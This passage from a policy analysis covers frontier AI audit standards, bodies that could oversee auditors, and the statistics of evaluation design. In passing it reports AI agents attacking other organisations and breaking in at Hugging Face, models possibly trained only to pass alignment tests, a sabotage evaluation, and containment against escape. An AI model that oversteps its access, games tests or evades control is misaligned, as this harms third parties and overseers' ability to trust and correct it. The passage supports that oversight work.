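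AEF-1 is voluntary, but it could gain force without new legislation. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to serve as a stopgap until formal requirements exist. If most auditors follow AEF-1 by 2028, the Illinois Attorney General could argue that it is among the "generally accepted auditing standards" in the state's law.

### Standards for the test

The most detailed official guidance on testing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on NIST's AI 800-2, which was still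 an initial public draft when the network cited it.

The network wants evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before they choose a test. They should give a testable definition of what they are measuring, list what they leave out, and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant. In the dispute over "serious help" with cyberattacks, the auditor would have to write down whether the phrase means help for a novice or for a specialist before anyone ran the model. The auditor would then check whether existing tests are too easy or too hard, whether they have enough questions, and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

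An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may change the prompts between runs, for example to reduce refusals, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If software grades the answers, the evaluator should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgments. Under these instructions, a developer challenging the results could ask for the log of changes or the comparison with human graders, and an auditor without either would be in a weak position.

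But the network's guidance covers only automated evaluations that already exist, and mostly tests of capability. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, trying to defeat a model's safeguards, or studying how much a model helps people. It also refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. Hacking tests often involve agents, and the best test of "serious help" would compare novices with and without the model. Both sides could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still disagree about the central issue.

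The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 42119-2 explains how to apply general software-testing practice to AI systems. It describes a testing process but sets no pass mark for hacking ability or biological knowledge.

The network has run three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks and setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. A country can therefore be credited as a contributor to a joint method that it could not repeat or change by itself.

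Testing a whole system is harder than testing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that participants in the network's San Diego discussions agreed that evaluators should test systems, but had no settled best practice for doing so. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a system, and then to several AI agents, adds sources of variation to the result.

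For some risks, there may not be enough science to standardise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. That is a strong reason to leave pass marks out of a loss-of-control standard for now, but evaluators could still agree on a standard for what evidence developers must disclose while the methods improve.

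### Standards for the report

Auditors and developers can agree more easily on what a report must contain than on what a test must measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that accompany new models, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, the documents should explain what each test measures, how staff ran it and how its results affected decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a broader template, based on a survey of 28 earlier works. The template covers the auditor's identity, the scope, the methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process and any review of the work.

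A reporting standard can require auditors and developers to state how many attempts they made per flaw, even though it can't settle whether ten attempts are better than one. A reader who sees a 5% success rate next to "one attempt per flaw" can then estimate how much higher the rate might be for a persistent attacker. Groups drafting later standards could also build on these reports by comparing what auditors did.

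The main difficulty is deciding how much to reveal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. An auditor could therefore describe the procedure in full and keep the software flaws secret. Even the institutes in the network have not agreed on a format. According to UK AISI, participants in San Diego thought templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be.

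### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, evaluators and researchers published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about auditors who work inside AI companies. It had more than 100 signatories at launch, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and more than 200 by October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

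The signatories want every frontier company to embed evaluators under at least five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with staff.
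- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or for choosing "reasonable evaluation methods", and funding continues in these cases.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

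The fourth condition matters most for disputes over method, but the letter does not define "reasonable". A developer that dislikes a ten-attempt test could end the contract and call the method unreasonable, and the letter does not name anyone to decide whether it was. The signatories also leave open how long redactions may last, who would fund evaluators after a dispute, and who would enforce the conditions. They call their list incomplete and want conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, with AEF-1 as one example.

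Developers had described outside assessment more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, accepted that outsiders can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but recommended assessments only "where appropriate". A shared standard would have to specify when outside assessments are appropriate; otherwise, the companies would decide case by case.

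### What governments have promised

Three days after the letter, political leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at first, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Jefferson Public Radio reported that support later grew to nearly 30 countries. The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified, independent evaluators with sufficient access. They call on governments to develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

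The statement is not binding and has no thresholds or testing procedure (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also does not specify who would write the common standards or what would make an evaluator qualified. The original signatories did not include the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, or Britain and France. "Mandatory" testing would need national laws, and the countries best placed to pass useful ones had not signed.

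France joined a narrower group in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by technical standards that keep pace with the models. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and create a public repository. The commitment to publish is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the reports appear and are comparable. Keeping the standards up to date is harder, given that the network took 20 months to produce guidance on the simplest kind of evaluation.

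In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards, which would stop AI systems from escaping their test environments, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. These standards would make testing safer but would not show whether a test is accurate.

### A board that keeps revising

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and keep them up to date. They argue that audit standards alone are insufficient and can do harm, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards that nobody follows will multiply. They compare AI with aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and accounting, where lasting institutions support the written rules. They also want audits to cover the whole development process,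 not just the finished system.

Their argument that formal standards go out of date is convincing for tests. A set of 200 software flaws stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly all of them, which evaluators call saturation. Its results also become misleading if developers train models on the flaws, even by accident. A formal standard that named those flaws could stay in force for years after either happened. A board could replace the flaws in weeks, or raise the number of attempts the test allows if criminals started to use AI agents that try a thousand times.

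Industry groups prefer international consensus bodies, which the California Chamber of Commerce argued can draw on thousands of experts. An international standard would also spare developers from running separate hacking tests for Illinois, California and the EU. This is a good argument against giving every jurisdiction its own board, which could produce the inconsistency that Manheim and colleagues fear. It is weaker against a single board that many jurisdictions recognise. That board could also consult the same experts without giving them all a vote.

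Another fear is that early standards will favour particular methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that evaluators who automate grading tend to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they care about. The network chose automated tests for its first guidance because new evaluators will probably run them first. If governments made that guidance compulsory now, companies would have a reason to pay for automated tests and neglect slower studies with novices. Disagreements among experts create a similar risk. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) gives the example of fairness, for which experts have proposed competing mathematical definitions. Anyone writing an audit standard has to choose one or accommodate several.

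However, delaying a shared standard favours developers, whose existing methods prevail in the meantime because they run their tests first and usually choose the auditor. A board could reduce the risk of an early mistake by revising the standard often, provided its members did not all come from the organisations whose tests it adopted.

US law would make it hard to revise the standard often. An agency can safely adopt only a particular edition of a private standard, so if a private board issued four editions a year, the agency would have to adopt each one. A public board with its own rulemaking power would avoid that problem but would have to consult the public before most changes. Its statute could let it replace test questions quickly while requiring consultation on pass marks.

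The work is probably best divided between an international committee and a board. An auditor's duties to disclose conflicts, keep records and report limitations change slowly, so the committee can take two or three years to write them. The choice of tests and the number of attempts need review at least once a year, which suits a board. Under either body, companies could still do as little as the standard allows. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Drafters should therefore assume that most companies will do only what the text requires.

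### How to judge a draft standard

Anyone who will vote on, adopt or work under a draft standard can check five features of it. The table uses a draft standard for hacking tests as an example.

| Feature | Accept the draft if | Send it back if |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It names the harm, the likely attacker and the version of the system under test | It promises to establish that a model is "safe" |
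| Reproducibility | It fixes the attempts, tools, computing budget and scoring, and gives a margin within which two laboratories should agree | It asks only for "rigorous" or "appropriate" testing |
| Room for new risks | Auditors must report serious dangers outside the listed tests, and can add tests with written reasons | A model that passes the listed tests automatically passes the audit |
| Revision date | It expires or comes up for review within about a year, and someone can suspend a spoiled test sooner | It stays in force until a committee finds time to revise it |
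| Record of dissent | It lists the main objections, who made them and why the drafters rejected them | It reports only that the group reached consensus |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting the scope of a finding to the version, uses and conditions in the auditor's record. An updated model would need a new review. A draft standard that lets a developer apply last year's result to a new model should fail on this point, even if its test is excellent.

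Drafters should calculate the margin for reproducibility. Suppose two laboratories each draw 200 software flaws independently from the same large pool, and the model's true success rate is 20%. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200), or four percentage points. The two scores will be within eight points of each other about 96% of the time, but within two points only about 43% of the time. A draft that required agreement within two points would reject most pairs of competent laboratories. If the drafters want a tighter margin, they need to require more flaws or have both laboratories use the same ones.

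Drafters may resist recording dissent because a list of objections gives lawyers material for a challenge. But the list also helps people who apply the standard later. If the drafters chose ten attempts and recorded the objection that real attackers make hundreds, an auditor who sees attackers' habits change will know which assumption has failed. ISO's definition of consensus does not require unanimity, so a standard can be published without any sign that its drafters seriously disagreed. A regulator that adopts the standard is better off learning of the disagreement from the drafters than from a developer's lawyer.

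## Choosing a body to oversee the auditors

Auditors can apply a good standard badly, or interpret it to suit a client. Five kinds of body could decide whether an auditor's work was good enough. The table shows how each usually works.

| Model | Who writes the rules | Who inspects auditors | Who usually pays | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors police themselves | Their own association | Other auditors | The developer pays its auditor | The association, then the courts |
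| Competing licensed verifiers | Government sets the goal, and each verifier proposes its methods | The licensing agency | The developer pays the verifier it chooses | The agency, or a court if a verifier loses its licence |
| Industry-run body under public supervision | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The body | Member companies, through fees | An appeal panel, the supervisor, then the courts |
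| Public oversight board | The board, with a regulator's approval | The board's own staff | A compulsory levy on companies | The regulator, then the courts |
| The regulator itself | The regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers or the companies it regulates | The courts |

### Auditors policing themselves

Frontier AI auditors in the United States now mostly supervise themselves. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. The accord sets no detailed standards for the auditor's tests, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

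The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. Such enforcement would work against a developer that hired no auditor, but would be much harder to use against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not define an adequate audit.

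Auditors could review each other's work, but they form a small community. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs and Christiano joined after the investigation ended. The connection does not show that METR got anything wrong, but under peer review many evaluators would have to judge friends, former colleagues or competitors.

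American accountants relied on peer review until 2002, and large firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review shortly after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen had audited. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

### A market of licensed verifiers

In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As summarised by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete on how best to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

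Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar model built on independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed IVOs compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. The policy analyst Keller Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties, while Fathom's IVOs could punish a developer only by dropping it as a client.

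Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for independent verification after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations in July. The public learned of these failures only because the companies disclosed them, and no independent institution would have found them. This is a good argument for giving outsiders continuous access, but it supports giving that access to a government inspector equally well.

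The most detailed version of the model is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the successor to the Great American AI Act draft. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version kept the draft's twice-yearly reviews by licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under that version, an Under Secretary of Commerce could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. This requirement is stricter than California's licensing law and would let the Under Secretary reject an applicant that planned only one attempt at each software flaw.

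The Under Secretary could also order a repeat assessment to check an IVO's findings. An IVO would lose its licence if, for example, it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. In the last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Victims of an AI disaster could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so fear of losing the licence would have to be IVOs' main incentive to be careful.

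The bill's verification rules gave a developer no formal appeal against an IVO's finding, even if it objected to the IVO's method. The developer had 14 days to describe its response to the recommended corrections, and the IVO then gave an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The developer could then seek a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, followed by court review, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer might therefore get its first independent ruling on the test only after the government had suspended its model.

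### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main objection to competing verifiers is that they will compete to please the developers who pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government recognition, as IVOs would, but any penalty for lenient grading would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while a strict agency would lose business immediately.

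Customers may not push for stricter audits. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections, but a company buying AI may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

Fathom proposes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Whether this deters bad work depends on how often officials detect it. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and would lose a licence worth $50 million if caught. Leniency is profitable if the annual chance of detection is below 10%. If only a disaster would expose the verifier, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the expected annual penalty is $500,000. If officials instead repeat a third of its assessments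 each year, and each repeat has a 50% chance of exposing the leniency, the expected annual penalty rises to about $8 million.

A licensing scheme could therefore avoid the failure of the rating agencies if officials routinely repeated assessments. The July bill allowed repeat assessments but did not require a minimum number. It would also have created a market with very few customers. If six developers qualified and split their work equally among three IVOs, an IVO would lose half its business when one client left.

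The Foundation for American Innovation expects verifiers to build up track records. If verifiers compete, one that finds a better way to test agents could win work from a rival with outdated tests. But developers would choose which verifier to hire, and they might value speed and discretion more than accuracy.

### Separating facts from political choices

Freedman, quoted by Scholl, argues more broadly that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Experts would measure the risk, and elected officials would decide how much of it to accept. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an author from Fathom, adds that people who want faster AI development and those who want it slower both need to know how quickly it is advancing, and currently rely mostly on what developers tell them.

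Scholl calls the separation fanciful and gives the example of vaccines, which face political attacks despite being safe. The example shows that good evidence can fail to persuade people, but independent measurement is still useful to officials who want to act on evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that some choices of method, such as which attackers a hacking test should imitate, depend on values. Freedman's separation would work best if the government specified the attacker and the acceptable level of risk, and let verifiers design a test to match.

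The July version of the FRONTIER Act, however, defined adequate risk control as control that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and left an IVO to judge whether a developer had achieved it. The IVO would have to weigh faster medical research, for example, against a small chance of a biological attack. Freedman wants politicians to make exactly this kind of choice, yet Fathom praised the bill for setting one public standard.

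### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them and punishes violations. It gets most of its income from fees those firms pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal appeals court.

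In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

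FINRA oversees brokers rather than auditors, and the body Hassabis proposes would likewise oversee developers. It would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories, while outside auditors helped with assessments and new benchmarks. Developers would therefore have to take most objections about method to the body itself. Hassabis wants it to update its tests perhaps quarterly and eventually to build secret ones without developers' help, which would make it harder to train models to pass. He does not propose an appeal procedure, although a mandatory test would need one.

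Among the chief executives of other developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines Hassabis's plan and compares industry funding to the payments that undermined credit ratings. As a safeguard, FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. The paper proposes separating the task of defining "safe" from testing, and allowing no AI company's money to influence the definition. Industry could pay for shared testing tools instead.

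Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, according to a report in The Information described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing before release, for incident reports and for certifying outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

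Without a federal supervisor, the authority would give outsiders nowhere to appeal, unlike FINRA. A developer's association could control the certificate of an auditor whose strict methods had annoyed that developer. According to 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, possible scientific advisers included Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, although the organisers had not approached everyone on their list. Barnes would bring rare expertise, but would have to stay out of any decision about certifying METR or its competitors.

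### How a public board oversees financial auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron's collapse and gave it the powers that peer review lacked. The PCAOB writes standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, and the SEC must approve those standards. The SEC also appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so they cannot pay less if they dislike an inspection.

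The board's staff inspect firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. They select audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. They found that the auditor had not done so in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. But they show how much poor work a regulator could miss if it waited for companies to collapse.

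An audit firm can comment on a draft inspection report and ask the SEC to review an assessment it still disputes. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay confidential if it corrects the problems within a year. This encourages the firm to correct them but keeps its clients from learning about them. For serious violations, the board can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from auditing listed companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC, which may cancel or change the penalty, and then to a federal appeals court.

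The PCAOB has had its own problems with independence. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. It then used the information to revise its work on those audits. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this and a separate matter of cheating on training exams. An AI board would face a similar risk, since inspectors and auditors would come from the same small group of specialists.

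Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want waiting periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes frontier audits, and its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). Advocates of the rival models are therefore less separate than their proposals suggest, though these ties don't undermine the comparison with accounting.

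A board of this kind could settle the dispute over attempts more effectively than a licensing agency that only approved plans. Its inspectors could take the auditor's records, run the test again with one attempt and with ten, and ask the auditor to defend the number it chose. They would need access to the same version of the model, so the law would have to require developers to preserve it.

### Platform audits in the EU

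Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, but nobody specifically inspects the auditors. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must be replaced after ten years.

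Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how these audits work. The platform first describes its internal controls to the auditor and shares any benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor then assesses the risk of missing a violation, chooses procedures and samples, and explains the choices in its report. It must reach one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor can choose "positive with comments" if it accepts that the platform complies but has reservations about its benchmarks. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

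These rules say much more about the form an auditor's reasoning must take than about which tests to run. To assess whether a platform has met its duty to reduce risks to children, one auditor might check whether staff followed company policy, while another might create test accounts and record what the algorithm recommends. Both approaches could satisfy the regulation, but the second would probably find more.

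A platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It later publishes the audit report and its response, so readers can see where the two sides disagree. The Act does not create a tribunal to settle these disagreements. The European Commission can read both documents, investigate and reach a different conclusion from the auditor's, but it decides whether the platform broke the law, and only indirectly whether the auditor chose a good method.

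The Commission would have a similar role if it oversaw frontier AI evaluators directly, for example through the AI Office's proposed scores. Australia may also give the job to a regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government announced plans in November 2026 for a regulator that would enforce mandatory rules on frontier developers, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. Under the plans, the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

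A regulator can act faster than a separate board because it does not need anyone else's approval to reject a poor audit. But a regulator that has relied on an auditor's report may be reluctant to admit that the report was poor. If the regulator inspects auditors itself, the staff who inspect them should not also use the reports to decide cases.

### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor faces less pressure from the developer funding its work if that developer cannot choose the auditor. A public body could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay auditors from the pooled fees and assign them to companies. California's expert report in November recommended considering state assignment of auditors.

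The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

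The experiment shows that auditors' findings can depend heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the auditors. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Checking a smoke reading is also easier than checking whether a model would resist human control.

Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A public body could preserve some of that competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings inspectors could reproduce. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the inspectors instead of the developers. The body would also have to assign audits by specialty and let developers object to an auditor for a conflict of interest, but not for using a strict method.

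The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment, and could refuse to cover a developer that chose weak tests. Insurance works best for losses the insurer can afford. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an AI-assisted attack could cause $50 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. Insurance could support audits for ordinary commercial risks, but a public body would still have to oversee tests for catastrophic ones.

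On this evidence, a public board funded by a compulsory levy and able to assign auditors looks like the best choice for overseeing mandatory frontier audits. The board could be small, since if six developers each received two reports a year, it could repeat a quarter of the assessments by doing only three. It should decide whether an auditor followed the standard, subject to appeal, but leave elected officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

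Until such a board exists, a legislature could borrow a disclosure rule from American securities law. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose significant recent disagreements with the former auditor, including any about the audit's scope or procedure. The former auditor must then state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, a developer could still dismiss an auditor who insisted on ten attempts, but the regulator and the next auditor would know why.

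## Choosing and defending a test when practitioners disagree

An auditor who insists on giving a model ten attempts at each software flaw must be able to justify that number. No binding standard yet provides a justification, and competent practitioners disagree about the number of attempts, sample sizes, grading and how to interpret results when a model shows signs of recognizing a test. Many of these disagreements shrink once each side states which question its test is meant to answer, because a number that is right for one question can be badly wrong for another.

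### How many attempts to allow

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Which figure is relevant depends on whether the question is about one try or 50.

| Question | Figure to report | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one request produce a working attack? | Success rate on a single try | 5% |
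| How likely is a patient attacker to get a working attack within 50 tries? | Chance of at least one success | 92% |
| How much effort would that attacker need? | Average number of tries up to the first success | 20 |

The 92% figure applies to an attacker who can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing. A criminal can tell whether attack code works, and so can discard 49 failures with little effort. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might need a laboratory and several weeks to check each version. An intruder also can't make 50 attempts if the third sets off an alarm.

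An average success rate across tasks can also hide how much a model would gain from repeated tries. For example, a model might have an average single-try success rate of 5% on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, it should solve about 92 of them given 50 tries at each. If it always solves five tasks and can never solve the other 95, it will still solve only five. An auditor with only the average cannot tell these two cases apart, so the records should show the result of every attempt at every task.

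Tools, extra training and computing time also raise scores. A developer may object that no real user would have a team of specialists tune the model for a month. The auditor can best answer this by specifying before testing which attacker the test simulates, estimating that attacker's skill and budget, and showing that the test stayed within them. Plotting the score against effort also helps. If the score had levelled off when testing stopped, the auditor can say that more effort would probably not have changed the conclusion. If it was still climbing, the report should call the result a lower bound.

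### Success once or success every time

For some purposes, a single success proves very little. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

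The gap is about as large as chance alone could produce. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. But the errors might also cluster on a few questions that the model usually gets wrong, and those errors would be easier to find and fix. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already answered incorrectly, so 86% is a poor estimate of reliability on everyday questions. It is better evidence that a model can score high on single tries and still be frequently inconsistent.

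When auditors test a dangerous ability, such as writing attack code, the model's best result matters most because they want to know whether it ever succeeds. The worst result matters most for a safeguard, such as a filter that should block requests for that code, since they need to know whether it ever fails. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 50 will get through about 39% of the time. A developer that reports single-try scores for both the ability and the filter makes the model look less capable and the filter more reliable than a persistent attacker would find them.

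### How many trials are enough

At the usual 95% confidence, 300 independent trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 1%. Lower rates remain possible, so the result doesn't justify reporting a rate of zero. A model that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If customers use the model a million times a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures daily.

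If a test produces no failures, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. When each trial occupies an AI agent for a whole day, a developer can reasonably object that 3,000 of them would cost more than the rest of the audit. The auditor could run fewer trials and accept a weaker conclusion, or search for the conditions most likely to cause a failure. Such a search can't estimate how often failures occur, but finding one would disprove a claim that there are none.

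Repeated runs of the same scenario may add little information. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, the auditor in effect has 30 observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%. More scenarios are usually a better use of money than more repeats, although some repeats are needed to measure how much a model's behaviour varies.

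Refusals also shrink the sample. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. A refusal gives no evidence about what the model would do if it agreed to help, so if a model refused 200 of 300 tasks, the auditor should calculate the limit from the remaining 100, which gives about 3%.

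### Wrong answer keys and dishonest passes

Graders have to decide what to do when a strong model disagrees with the official answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model reached the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the model turned out to have found errors in the human solutions.

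Some practitioners would freeze the answer key before the test so that nobody can adjust it to suit a result, while others would correct it whenever they find an error. Correcting the key was clearly right for the physics calculations, but it can bias a score if graders recheck only answers they marked wrong, because every change then raises the score. An auditor can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of answers marked right, and by hiding from the reviewers which answer came from the model. The audit report should give the score before and after the corrections, with the reason for each change.

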